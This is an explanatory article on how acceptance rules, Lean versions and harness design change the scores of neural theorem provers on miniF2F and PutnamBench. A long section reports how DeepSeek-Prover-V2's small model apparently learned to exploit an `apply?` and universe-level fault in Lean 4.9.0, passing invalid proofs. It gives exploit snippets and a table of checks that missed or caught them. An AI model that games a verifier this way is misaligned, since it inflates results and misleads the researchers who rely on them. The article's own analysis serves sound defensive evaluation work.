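# How Proof-Checking Rules Affect Comparisons of Neural Theorem Provers

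## How a Lean proof is checked and a prover is scored

A neural theorem prover is a program that uses a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model, to write mathematical proofs in a formal language. A second program, the proof assistant, checks every step of the proof. Many current provers work in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant that had its first stable release in September 2023. They rely on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that changes daily and holds more than 170,000 theorems and lemmas. Researchers compare provers by counting how many problems from a fixed collection each one proves.

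These scores depend on choices that research groups make differently, even though mechanical checking makes the scores look more objective than most in AI research. The choices include the axioms a proof may use, the version of Lean, the time allowed for a check and how the surrounding software recognises a finished proof. If one group reports 80% and another 85%, some or all of the gap may come from these choices rather than a better prover.

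### miniF2F and PutnamBench

Two benchmarks appear in most comparisons. One, *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021), has 488 formal problem statements, split evenly into a validation half for development and a test half of 244 problems for reported scores. The test half contains 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 60 from American school competitions, 130 from MATH, an existing dataset of competition exercises, and 34 others. The best model tested in the paper proved 24.6% of the test half with one attempt per problem. ByteDance's Seed-Prover has since proved 243 of the 244, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

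*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a harder benchmark. It contains 1,692 formal versions, written for three proof assistants, of 640 problems from the William Lowell Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The Lean part has since grown to 672 problems, according to the *PutnamBench* website. About 60% of Putnam problems require the contestant to find an answer as well as prove it correct. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so a prover can either receive it or have to find it, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which. In 2024, all the methods tested in the paper together proved less than 1% of the problems. By 25 August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 Lean problems, at an average cost of about $74 each.

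One problem accounts for 0.41 percentage points on the miniF2F test half and 0.15 points on the Lean part of PutnamBench. A few wrongly accepted proofs can therefore change the order of the provers near the top of either scale.

### From a statement to an accepted theorem

One miniF2F problem is to prove that *ab* ≤ 1 whenever *a* and *b* are real numbers with *a*² + *b*² = 2. In Lean 4 the statement looks like this:

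```lean
theorem algebra_sqineq_2unitcircatblt1 (a b : ℝ)
    (h₀ : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement: a name, two variables, a hypothesis called `h₀` and the conclusion. The proof belongs after `by`, where the file has only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A prover has to replace `sorry` with a proof script, which consists of commands called tactics that each build part of the proof. GPT-f, the language-model prover that Zheng and colleagues tested, needed one line:

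```lean
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` searches for a proof of an inequality by combining known inequalities. The model gave it three facts, in brackets, each stating that some square is at least zero. The useful one is (*a* − *b*)² ≥ 0, which expands to 2*ab* ≤ *a*² + *b*² = 2. Zheng and colleagues point out that `nlinarith` cannot solve this problem without such hints.

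Lean's elaborator then runs the tactic in the line and produces a proof term, a fully explicit expression in Lean's core language that Lean can check. In that language, every proposition is a type and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking the type of a term. The elaborator is large and users can extend it with their own tactics, but nobody has to assume that it works correctly. If a bug in `nlinarith` produced a wrong term, the next component would reject it. The introduction to the Lean manual explains that bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the whole system.

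The kernel, a small type checker written in C++, then receives the elaborated statement and the proof term and checks that the term has the right type. It does not search for proofs or fill gaps. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* mentions independent re-implementations in Rust and in Lean itself, which let programmers check one kernel against another. When the kernel accepts the term, the formal statement is guaranteed to follow from the definitions, theorems and axioms that Lean has already recorded.

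That guarantee applies to the statement the elaborator produces from the source text. A Lean file can define new notation in one command and use it in the next, so a line above the theorem could change the meaning of `a * b ≤ 1` without changing its text. The kernel would then correctly accept a proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

After accepting a theorem, Lean adds it to the environment, which *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about the kernel, defines as a map from names to declarations. Later proofs can cite the theorem by name. When Lean finishes the file, it saves the new declarations to disk in compiled form. Declarations normally reach the environment only through the kernel, but Lean gives users enough freedom that a badly written or hostile program can bypass it. Replay tools run the saved declarations through the kernel a second time.

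The last step takes place outside Lean. A harness, the software that sends a model's proofs to the proof assistant, reads the response and records a pass or a fail. Some harnesses call Lean directly, and others go through a REPL, a program that receives Lean code and sends messages back. The harness in *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) puts several candidate proofs into one file under different names, runs Lean once, and uses the line numbers in Lean's messages to match each error to its candidate. For each candidate, it extracts whether Lean accepted the proof, what errors occurred and where, and which goals remain open if the script ran without error but did not finish the proof.

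The harness is ordinary software with no mathematical guarantee, and its mistakes directly affect the score. For example, Lean reports `sorry` as a warning, not an error, so a harness that checks only for errors would mark the untouched benchmark file above as solved.

Even with a correct harness and kernel, a formal statement may not express the problem its writer meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a statement that overlooks this can be false or much easier than intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks over 13 released versions of five benchmarks and obtained machine-checkable evidence of 398 defects, including unprovable statements and trivially true ones. Such defects can lower or raise scores. Two provers solved none of 20 unprovable statements, but solved three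 and two after Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that every tested prover scored lower on a corrected miniF2F, because the corrections undid many simplifications. All provers tested on the same version of a benchmark face the same defects, but the conditions for accepting a proof can differ even between groups that use identical statements.

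### Axioms and `sorry`

An axiom is a statement that Lean takes as true without proof. Anyone can add one, and the kernel has no way to test whether it is true. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example of what can follow:

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The kernel accepts both lines. From a false axiom everything follows, and the derivation of 2 = 5 is perfectly valid.

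Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms, known as the standard axioms:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one element, one can take an element from it.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation holds between two objects, the objects become equal in the quotient by that relation.

Even the short theorem about *ab* depends on them, because Mathlib's construction of the real numbers does.

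The placeholder `sorry` works through a fourth axiom, `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of anything. A theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof correctly passes the kernel and enters the environment like any other, because it does follow from `sorryAx`. The remaining three of Lean's seven built-in axioms allow proofs to rely on compiled code.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms that the theorem's proof depends on. For a finished proof in ordinary mathematics, Lean prints a list such as `[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`. If the proof depends, even indirectly, on a lemma that contains `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. `Lean.trustCompiler` means the proof relies on compiled code, and any unfamiliar name means somebody has declared an extra axiom.

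This check is enough for most human users. Lean's guide to validating proofs separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This classification fits the way developers train provers, harsh as it may seem when no deception is intended. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for each accepted proof, so a script that passes a faulty check earns the same reward as a real proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that raises the reward, and they cite incomplete proofs from 2025 that passed because of a fault involving Lean's `apply?` tactic.

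### The acceptance rule

The full set of conditions under which an evaluation counts a submitted proof as valid is its acceptance rule. A complete rule settles these points:

- The theorem has the statement given in the benchmark, with its meaning unchanged.
- Lean reports no errors.
- Neither the proof nor anything it depends on contains `sorry` or another placeholder.
- The proof depends only on permitted axioms and uses only permitted tactics.
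- The check runs in a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib.
- The check finishes within fixed limits on time and memory.
- Optionally, a separate program replays the compiled declarations through the kernel, apart from the run that produced them.

A rule that is too loose leads to false acceptance of invalid proofs, and one that is too strict or runs in an unsuitable setting leads to false rejection of valid ones. The rule also determines the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be a real proof. If the rule allows only the standard axioms, the trusted base includes the kernel and the harness. If the rule also permits `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code, the trusted base includes Lean's compiler as well.

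Some projects publish their rules in this form. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, checks community submissions in Lean 4.19.0 without Mathlib, permits only the standard axioms, and runs each check in a fresh container with no network access. It also builds the theorem from its own stored copy of the statement, which leaves a submission little room to replace the problem with an easier one. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) requires the kernel to accept a proof term for the exact goal, with no placeholders or unfilled gaps, in a fixed environment with a matching Mathlib. Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems accepts a solution if it passes comparator, a program that replays the proof and compares the proved statement with the original.

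The conditions on tactics and time were already affecting scores in 2021. Zheng and colleagues applied the same method to Lean and to Metamath, a proof assistant without powerful tactics. With one attempt per problem, it proved 24.6% of the test half of miniF2F in Lean and 1.3% in Metamath, and they attributed most of the difference to tactics such as `nlinarith`. They also ran a simple search program that contains no model and behaves identically on every run. It solved 44 test problems with a budget of 16 search steps, 43 with 32, and 44 with 64. The drop to 43 came from time limits on individual tactics, since more searching cannot itself lose a proof.

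### Scores and confounds

The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is accepted. To reduce noise, researchers often make more than *k* attempts and average. If *c* out of *n* attempts on a problem succeed, the estimated chance that *k* attempts include a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Two successes in ten attempts give 0.2 for *k* = 1 and about 0.78 for *k* = 5.

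The meaning of *k* has become less clear. In Xue's thread *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos* (2026) on the Lean community's chat server, Jason Rute recalled that pass@n first meant *n* independent outputs of a language model. Researchers then applied the term to search programs and agents, where a single attempt may involve thousands of calls to a model. Some now report 64 runs of up to 1,000 calls each as pass@64\*1000, while others report them as pass@64. Rute gave the example of Hilbert and Aleph Prover, which use similar methods and cost about the same to run but appear on the PutnamBench leaderboard with very different values of *n*.

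A large *k* also magnifies faults in the acceptance rule. Suppose a harness wrongly accepts one failed attempt in a thousand, independently each time. A prover that cannot solve a given problem would have a 0.1% chance of getting credit for it at *k* = 1, about 3% at *k* = 32 and about 64% at *k* = 1,024. Real faults are less random, but a prover that makes more attempts still has more chances to trigger one.

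It helps to write the score as S(*M*, *R*), the share of benchmark problems for which prover *M* submits at least one proof that rule *R* accepts. *M* includes the model, its search procedure and its budget of attempts. *R* includes everything in the list of conditions above. Suppose one paper reports S(*M*₁, *R*₁) and a later paper reports S(*M*₂, *R*₂). The gain splits into two parts:

S(*M*₂, *R*₂) − S(*M*₁, *R*₁) = [S(*M*₂, *R*₂) − S(*M*₁, *R*₂)] + [S(*M*₁, *R*₂) − S(*M*₁, *R*₁)]

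The left bracket compares two provers under one rule, and the right bracket compares two rules on one prover. The papers report only the total. Because the prover and the rule changed together, their effects are confounded, and nobody can attribute the difference to the prover alone until the old prover has been evaluated under the new rule.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu measured the effect of changing only the checking rule, using 197 published proofs by Kimina-Prover-72B of problems in the test half of miniF2F. All 197 pass under a rule that allows proofs to rely on Lean's compiler. Under a stricter rule that does not, 186 pass, and the eleven that fail are exactly those that use `native_decide`. The same set of proofs therefore scores 80.7% of the 244 problems under the first rule and 76.2% under the second. The effect depends on the prover, since the stricter rule removed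 none of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 438 published miniF2F proofs. The lower Kimina figure may also be a little unfair to the prover, which could perhaps have found other proofs for some of the eleven problems if the stricter rule had applied from the start.

Such confounds are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F and report that papers often do not specify which one they tested on. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* ran three provers in Lean 4.9.0, to match the original papers, and a fourth in Lean 4.17.0. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating their table of miniF2F records as a direct comparison, because the entries differ in budgets, library versions and formal statements.

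The remedy is to check every prover's proofs under the same rule. Acharya and colleagues ran VERITAS and three rival methods in one harness, with the same language models and the same version of Mathlib. With GPT-6 Luna, VERITAS proved nine more theorems from the test half of miniF2F than the best rival. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it proved three more, which they attributed to noise. Both leads are smaller than the eleven proofs that Kimina-Prover lost when the rule changed. However, Acharya and colleagues re-implemented the rival methods, so those scores do not represent the original systems.

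## Unfinished proofs and the apply? fault in Lean 4.9

Acceptance rules exclude unfinished proofs, but harnesses use different methods to detect them, and each method has gaps. In spring 2025, these gaps let at least three invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 count as valid. The prover had just set records on miniF2F and PutnamBench, and its developers at first described the pattern behind the invalid PutnamBench proofs as a skill the model had discovered.

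### Ways to detect a placeholder

The simplest check searches the proof text for the word `sorry`. It is fast and does not need Lean, but it misses the synonym `admit` and the few tactics that insert a placeholder without either word appearing in the script. It also misses a `sorry` in the proof of a lemma cited from another file. A search that does not skip comments can reject a finished proof because the word occurs in one.

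A harness can instead read Lean's messages. When a declaration contains a placeholder, Lean normally prints the warning `declaration uses 'sorry'`, whichever tactic put it there. However, Lean warns only about the declaration that directly contains the placeholder, so if a theorem cites a lemma that ends in `sorry`, the warning appears for the lemma but not the theorem. A harness that checks only the messages for the theorem's own lines would accept the theorem. The method also fails if Lean does not print the warning.

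Tracing axioms with `#print axioms` also covers indirect use, but the harness must interpret the output correctly. A harness that rejects only output containing `sorryAx` will pass a theorem that does not exist, because Lean then prints an unknown-constant error instead of a list of axioms. In Jiang's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) on the Lean community's chat server, Jason Rute proposed a safer check that passes a theorem only if Lean prints its axioms and all of them are standard.

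The remaining method is to check that the environment contains a theorem with the expected name after Lean has processed the file. This detects files that appear to contain a theorem but never produce one. It does not detect an ordinary `sorry`, because Lean also adds theorems with placeholders to the environment. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, gave an artificial example in Zhu's thread *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (2025). If a user redefines the `theorem` command to do nothing, Lean will process a "proof" of a false statement without errors or warnings and add nothing to the environment.

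Some tools try to stop placeholders before a proof is complete. Pantograph, an interface between machine-learning programs and Lean, rejects any tactic that generates a `sorry` during proof search and checks again at the end, according to Leni Aniva in Jiang's thread. *LeanTree* (2025), another tool for proof search, bans the tactic `apply?` by default. A ban like this blocks only the tactics its developers thought of. Aniva also suggested a Lean option that would forbid new axioms and `sorry` for the rest of a file, but Mario Carneiro pointed out that a model could learn to switch the option off.

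### Benchmark statements that end in `sorry`

Because a benchmark statement that ends in `sorry` enters the environment like any other theorem, a later proof can cite it:

```lean
theorem target (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  sorry

theorem solution (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 :=
  target a b h
```

The second theorem has the right statement and no `sorry` in its proof, but it only repeats the unproved claim. Lean prints its warning about `target`, not `solution`. A harness that ignores this warning because it expects one about the benchmark's own statement would count the problem as solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the general loophole, in which a prover can prove a proposition by citing an axiom in the environment that states it. Listing the axioms that `solution` depends on exposes the trick, because `sorryAx` is among them.

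The harness can avoid this risk by replacing the `sorry` in the original theorem with the prover's script, because a proof cannot use the theorem it is proving as an established fact. The risk remains if the harness imports a whole file of unproved problems, since one problem may follow easily from another.

The command `proof_wanted`, from the Batteries library on which Mathlib builds, offers a way to publish a statement without making it available as a fact:

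```lean
proof_wanted target (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1
```

With `proof_wanted`, Lean checks that the statement is a well-formed proposition and that every name in it exists, then discards it without adding anything to the environment. A later proof that cites `target` therefore fails with an unknown identifier. Checking that `target` exists also becomes more useful, because the theorem exists only if the submission created it, whereas the `sorry` version creates it before the prover has done anything. The harness has to turn the statement into a real theorem before a prover can work on it, and it still has to check the submitted proof for placeholders.

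### DeepSeek-Prover-V2's unexpected results

DeepSeek released its prover at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models can reason in ordinary language before writing a proof or write the proof directly. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the larger model, with reasoning, proved 217 of the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F, or 88.9%, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem. With 1,024 attempts, it proved 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems. The best earlier PutnamBench result in their comparison was 8 of 644.

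When both models wrote proofs directly with 1,024 attempts, the smaller one unexpectedly solved more PutnamBench problems than the larger one, 23 against 16. The smaller model solved only 11 when it reasoned first. On miniF2F, however, both size and reasoning helped, as usual. With 8,192 attempts, the smaller model scored 75.0% without reasoning and 82.0% with it, while the larger model scored 78.3% and 88.9%.

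Thirteen of the small model's 23 PutnamBench solutions were to problems the large model had not solved, bringing the combined total to 62. In a paragraph headed "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues observed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, two items from Mathlib's theory of the sizes of sets. They suggested that this technique let the model solve problems that require careful handling of set sizes. They printed two of the proofs, for problem A4 of the 2005 competition and problem B4 of the 2007 competition.

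On 1 May, Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's thread that both printed proofs used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing substantial. Rute replied that either the PutnamBench statement was wrong or DeepSeek's harness was faulty, in which case its scores might be much too high. Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through the Kimina Lean Server, proof-checking software from the group behind Kimina-Prover, which classified it as valid only with a `sorry`. Pietro Monticone then found another proof with `apply?` among DeepSeek's published solutions to the validation half of miniF2F.

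InfoQ (2025) soon reported the doubts, quoting Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI. He wrote that the discussion suggested "the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense" and that they relied on an implicit `sorry`. Later checks supported this for the small model's printed proofs but not for the 49 proofs behind DeepSeek's main result.

### How Lean came to print no warning

The tactic `apply?` helps people write proofs by searching the library for lemmas that might apply to the current goal and printing them as suggestions. If one of them proves the goal, the tactic can use it; otherwise it closes the goal with a hidden `sorry`. Eric Wieser explained in Jiang's thread that users would otherwise see an annoying "unsolved goals" error on a goal they are still working on. An unsuccessful `apply?` left in a final proof therefore has the same effect as `sorry`, and Lean normally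 gives the same warning.

The warning disappeared in Lean 4.9.0 because of an interaction with universe levels. Lean arranges types in an infinite hierarchy of levels so that no type has to contain itself. A theorem can leave a level open and hold for every level, but then the open level must appear in the theorem's statement or the user must name it explicitly. If an open level appears only in the proof, Lean is supposed to report an error.

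Lean also has two kinds of `sorry`. Users write the ordinary kind, while Lean inserts a synthetic `sorry` in place of something it could not process so that it can continue with the rest of the file. The code that inserts a synthetic `sorry` is expected to report an error first. Lean then hides later messages that contain the synthetic `sorry`, since they presumably result from an error the user has already seen.

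Zhu traced the fault through Lean's source code:

1. `apply?` fails to prove the goal and inserts a synthetic `sorry` without reporting an error.
2. Lean finds a universe level in the proof that does not appear in the statement, and raises an error.
3. The error message includes the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean hides the message.
4. The error still stops Lean from finishing the theorem. Lean never sends it to the kernel or adds it to the environment, and it never reaches the code that prints `declaration uses 'sorry'`.
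5. Lean moves on to the rest of the file as if nothing had happened.

Morrison reduced the fault to three lines:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

The second line serves only to mention a type at an unspecified level. Lean 4.9.0 processes this apparent proof of a contradiction without an error or a warning. Using `f` afterwards fails because `f` does not exist. Zhu confirmed the explanation by replacing `apply?` with an explicit synthetic `sorry`, which also produced no message. When he used an ordinary `sorry` instead, the error appeared.

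The mechanism also explains the small model's supposed skill with cardinal numbers. `Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal number, which measures the size of a set, into a natural number. Cardinal numbers exist at every universe level, so a proof that treats an ordinary natural number as a cardinal and converts it back can leave a level open. A shortened version of an example that Rute posted in Jiang's thread has the form of the invalid proofs:

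```lean
theorem all_equal (n m : ℕ) : n = m := by
  calc
    n = Cardinal.toNat n := by simp
    _ = Cardinal.toNat m := by apply?
    _ = m := by simp
```

The first and last steps are harmless conversions. The middle step states the false claim, that any two natural numbers are equal, and leaves its proof to `apply?`.

The invalid miniF2F proof used the same trick on a true theorem, which says that if *n* non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least *n*. The proof stated the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which implies the result, but used `apply?` instead of proving the inequality. The open level came from `Type*`, which denotes a type at an unspecified level.

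### Whether the model learned to exploit the fault

In each round of reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues at DeepSeek sampled 256 problems and generated 32 proofs for each, or 8,192 in total. Each proof received a reward of 1 if DeepSeek's harness accepted it and 0 otherwise. A model that generated this many proofs could find the combination by chance, and the reward would then make the model more likely to use it again. Accepted proofs from an earlier stage of training also became training examples, so an invalid proof could influence later models that way too.

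Rute asked why the model did not use `apply?` everywhere, since it could apparently prove anything. Aniva suggested that training had not gone on long enough. Another reason is that `apply?` was not enough by itself. When Monticone tried to prove a contradiction with only `apply?`, Lean 4.9.0 printed the usual warning. To earn the reward with `apply?`, the model also had to introduce an open universe level, which is rarely useful in a competition problem.

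Thomas Zhu at first thought the combination was a coincidence. He changed his mind after finding that `Cardinal.toNat`, which the small model used "completely out of the blue", had the same effect as `Type*`. The repeated use of an irrelevant function that happens to hide the error is good evidence that training reinforced the trick. However, DeepSeek has not published its training records, so nobody outside the company can tell when the pattern first appeared. It may have started before the small model's own reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek first trained that model on proofs that the large model generated during its reinforcement learning.

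### Which checks caught the invalid proofs

Huajian Xin, a co-author of the DeepSeek paper, explained in Jiang's thread that the harness for the previous version, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, relied on Lean's warning messages, and that the new version should have used the same method. This harness could not detect a problem when Lean printed no warning. Auguste Poiroux independently rechecked DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and initially reported no problems, because his tool also depended on Lean's messages.

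The table shows how common checks treated proofs that used the fault. Most of the results come from the discussions that Jiang and Zhu started, and Rute's *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025) summarizes them.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the word `sorry` | Missed | The script contains only `apply?` |
| Messages in the code editor | Missed | Lean showed no error and no `sorry` warning |
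| REPL messages in Lean 4.9.0 | Missed | The REPL passes on Lean's messages |
| `lake build`, Lean's build command | Missed | The build succeeded, even with warnings set to count as failures |
| lean4checker, a replay tool | Missed | It replays saved declarations, and Lean had saved none for the theorem |
| `#print axioms` in Lean 4.9.0 | Caught | Lean reported an unknown constant |
| Citing the theorem in a later proof | Caught | Lean reported an unknown identifier |
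| Rob Lewis's autograder for student work | Caught | It could not find the theorem in the submission |
| SafeVerify | Caught | It could not find the theorem in the submission |
| Kimina Lean Server, Lean version not stated | Caught | It classified the first printed PutnamBench proof as using `sorry` |

The miniF2F proof produced minor warnings, for example about tactics that Lean never ran, but none mentioned `sorry`. The printed proof of the 2005 Putnam problem produced no warnings. The 2007 proof appeared to use the same trick, but Zhu could not run it as printed because of an indentation error, which may have come from typesetting.

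The failure of lean4checker to catch the fault is perhaps the most surprising result, since Rute calls replay the gold standard in general. Replay protects against declarations that reached the environment without a proper kernel check. The invalid theorem never reached the environment, so lean4checker had nothing to reject and finished successfully. `#print axioms` caught the fault only by accident. People use the command to find `sorryAx`, but here it failed because there was no theorem to examine.

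Lewis's autograder and SafeVerify, which compares a compiled proof with a reference statement, both start from the theorem that the submission is supposed to prove, so they reject a submission if that theorem is missing. When Morrison ran the autograder on the three-line example, it reported a missing declaration in Lean 4.9.0 and a proof containing `sorry` in Lean 4.15.0.

### Corrections to the published scores

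The fault did not affect DeepSeek's main miniF2F result, the test score of 217 out of 244, but it raised the validation score from 221 to 222, or by 0.41 percentage points. Deming Xu searched the 439 published test and validation proofs and found `apply?` only in the validation proof that Monticone had already identified. The developer of SafeVerify, who posts as GasStationManager, then adapted the program to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on the whole collection. SafeVerify rejected that proof and accepted all the others, including one that did not finish compiling until it was run on a machine with more memory.

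On PutnamBench, the fault mainly affected the 13 extra solutions by the small model. DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025. According to GasStationManager's description in Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the small model passed several PutnamBench problems through the bug, and adds that the large model's output did not show this behaviour. In a later audit, published in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) again found PutnamBench proofs by the small model that compile without the word `sorry` but depend on `sorryAx`.

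Participants in the thread showed that the two printed proofs were invalid, but they could not check the other eleven, which DeepSeek had not released. If all 13 were invalid, the small model's score would drop from 23 to 10, close to its score of 11 when it reasoned first. Its surprising advantage over the large model would disappear, and the combined total would return from 62 to 49. This pattern is suggestive, but it does not show that each of the 13 proofs was invalid.

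GasStationManager doubted that the large model was entirely free of the fault. The revised paper lowers the large model's result in one category of validation problems from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18, and DeepSeek removed the invalid miniF2F proof from its published files. He concluded that the large model had probably written the proof. However, the proof may have come from the 7-billion-parameter prover that, according to Ren and colleagues, was combined with the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 during training. The original table lists all 18 problems in that category as solved during training, rather than afterwards by the large model with 8,192 attempts.

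George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, separately checked the large model's 49 solutions. DeepSeek sent him the proofs, and on 3 June 2025 he reported that they had all passed SafeVerify. He also compared the formal statements with the original problems and found that two contained slight errors that made them much easier than intended. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the total became 47 of 657, still far above the earlier results. He called the prover "a step change improvement in AI for Math".

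| Score | First report | After correction | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test half, large model | 217 of 244 | 217 of 244 | None |
| miniF2F validation half | 222 of 244 | 221 of 244 | One proof used the `apply?` fault |
| PutnamBench, large model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 | Two formal statements were too easy |
| PutnamBench, extra problems solved by the small model | 13 | At most 11 | At least two proofs used the `apply?` fault |

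The reduction from 49 to 47 therefore reflects a correction to the benchmark, not to the acceptance rule. All 49 original proofs were valid for the statements DeepSeek received. Readers can easily miss this distinction when later papers quote only the final number. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, for example, compares its 86 PutnamBench solutions with DeepSeek's record of 47.

Ren and colleagues reported their result out of 658 problems but tested only the 649 that worked in Lean 4.9.0, so they counted the other nine as unsolved. The large model solved 7.4% of all 658 problems and 7.6% of the 649 it attempted.

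### Affected versions of Lean

Published accounts differ on when the fault ended. Morrison wrote that it was present up to Lean 4.12.0, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues refer to versions before 4.20.0. Lean's development history contains a fix corresponding to each version.

Lean 4.13.0 fixed the form of the fault that DeepSeek's prover used. Zhu traced the fix to change 5402 in Lean's repository, which moved the check for hidden universe levels to a later stage and improved recovery from errors. Lean could then get far enough to add the theorem to the environment and print the `sorry` warning. Zhu knew of no earlier report of the fault, so the developers may have fixed it without knowing that it could hide an invalid proof.

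On 3 May 2025, Zhu found a related case in the then-current version of Lean. It used `partial def`, which defines functions that Lean does not require to terminate, and put `apply?` inside the definition's type. Lean should have printed an error and a warning but printed neither. Two days later, Morrison announced that change 8231 had fixed this case and would be included in the third release candidate for Lean 4.20.0. Zhu's case was a definition, not a theorem, so 4.12.0 is the relevant limit for proofs like DeepSeek's.

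### The `#print axioms` fault in Lean 4.19

While investigating the invalid miniF2F proof, Zhu came across a separate fault in a newer version of Lean. It also involves an open universe level, which made the two easy to confuse, but it needs an ordinary `sorry` instead of `apply?`:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  sorry
#print axioms f
```

In the third release candidate for Lean 4.19.0, `#print axioms` wrongly listed no axioms for a similar theorem. Xu ran the same code in Lean 4.18.0 and got the correct answer, `sorryAx`. This fault therefore cannot have helped DeepSeek's prover, which ran in Lean 4.9.0, and DeepSeek's harness did not appear to use `#print axioms` anyway.

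Zhu attributed the wrong answer to the way newer versions of Lean process parts of a file in parallel. After the universe error, Lean recorded `f` in its general list of constants but not in the kernel's environment. `#print axioms` found the name in the general list, so it did not report an unknown constant. It then looked for the proof's axioms in the kernel's environment, found no entry for `f`, and returned an empty list. The kernel still rejected any later proof that cited `f`.

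Each fault gets past a different check. The `apply?` fault in Lean 4.9.0 hid the error message but made `#print axioms` fail visibly, while with the fault in Lean 4.19, Lean displayed the error but `#print axioms` reported no problem. Zhu therefore suggested that harnesses both reject files with errors and trace the axioms, which would have caught both cases. He regarded this as a temporary solution because a future prover might find a fault that gets past both checks.

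### A bug in Lean or in the harness

Participants in the discussion first suspected the REPL, which had recently had a different problem. Its tactic mode, in which a program submits a proof one tactic at a time, did not use Lean's kernel to check the terms that tactics produced. *NanoProof* (2026) reports that this weakness let a prover get 12 incorrect proofs accepted in the validation half of miniF2F. Lean rejected the example given in the paper, so the error was in the harness. The 12 problems make up 4.9% of that half, whereas DeepSeek lost only one validation proof.

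The `apply?` fault was harder to classify. Poiroux doubted that DeepSeek had used the REPL's tactic mode, since its previous prover had submitted complete files. Zhu initially blamed the REPL as well, but then compiled DeepSeek's solutions directly in Lean 4.9.0 and still saw no warning. He concluded that Lean itself was failing to produce the warning.

Rute considered the fault serious because a model had found a way to make a bad proof look correct using only standard tactics, and he at first called it a soundness bug. Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to errors in the kernel. He thought the main error was that an AI pipeline did not check whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute withdrew the term but maintained that most Lean users do not run an external checker and would have been deceived too.

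Morrison called it a "user interface bug", and a bad one, because Lean had appeared to accept a proof of a contradiction. But Morrison also said that anyone who builds an AI pipeline or an autograder is responsible for confirming that the claimed theorem is in the environment. Rute replied that Lean should provide reliable tools for this, because researchers would otherwise take shortcuts.

Zhu and Massot disagreed about whether to change the tactic itself. Zhu wanted `apply?` to leave the goal open when it finds no proof, and thought this would help human users as well as models. Massot did not want to make Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents, but he was open to an optional setting.

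Both sides were right about part of the failure. Lean failed to print an error message, and DeepSeek's harness took the missing message to mean that the kernel had accepted the theorem. The fault could affect any group that used Lean 4.12.0 or earlier and relied on messages in the same way, but the effect on its scores depended on whether its prover used the trick. Xin said that he had not seen `apply?` in any proof generated by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, even though DeepSeek had checked that prover's output with the same method.

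## Compiled computation and added axioms

Lean should have reported that the invalid `apply?` proofs were unfinished. A proof that uses `native_decide` is complete, and Lean accepts it by design, but it depends on an axiom about the result of running a compiled program. Research groups differ on whether to count such proofs. In March 2026 the Lean developers changed the names of these axioms, so a harness that rejected these proofs before an upgrade may accept them afterwards.

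### One calculation with `decide` and `native_decide`

No square number ends in 7. The last digit of *n*² depends only on the last digit of *n*, so it is enough to check the numbers from 0 to 9. In Lean, the check can look like this:

```lean
theorem squares :
    (List.range 10).all (fun n => n * n % 10 != 7) = true := by
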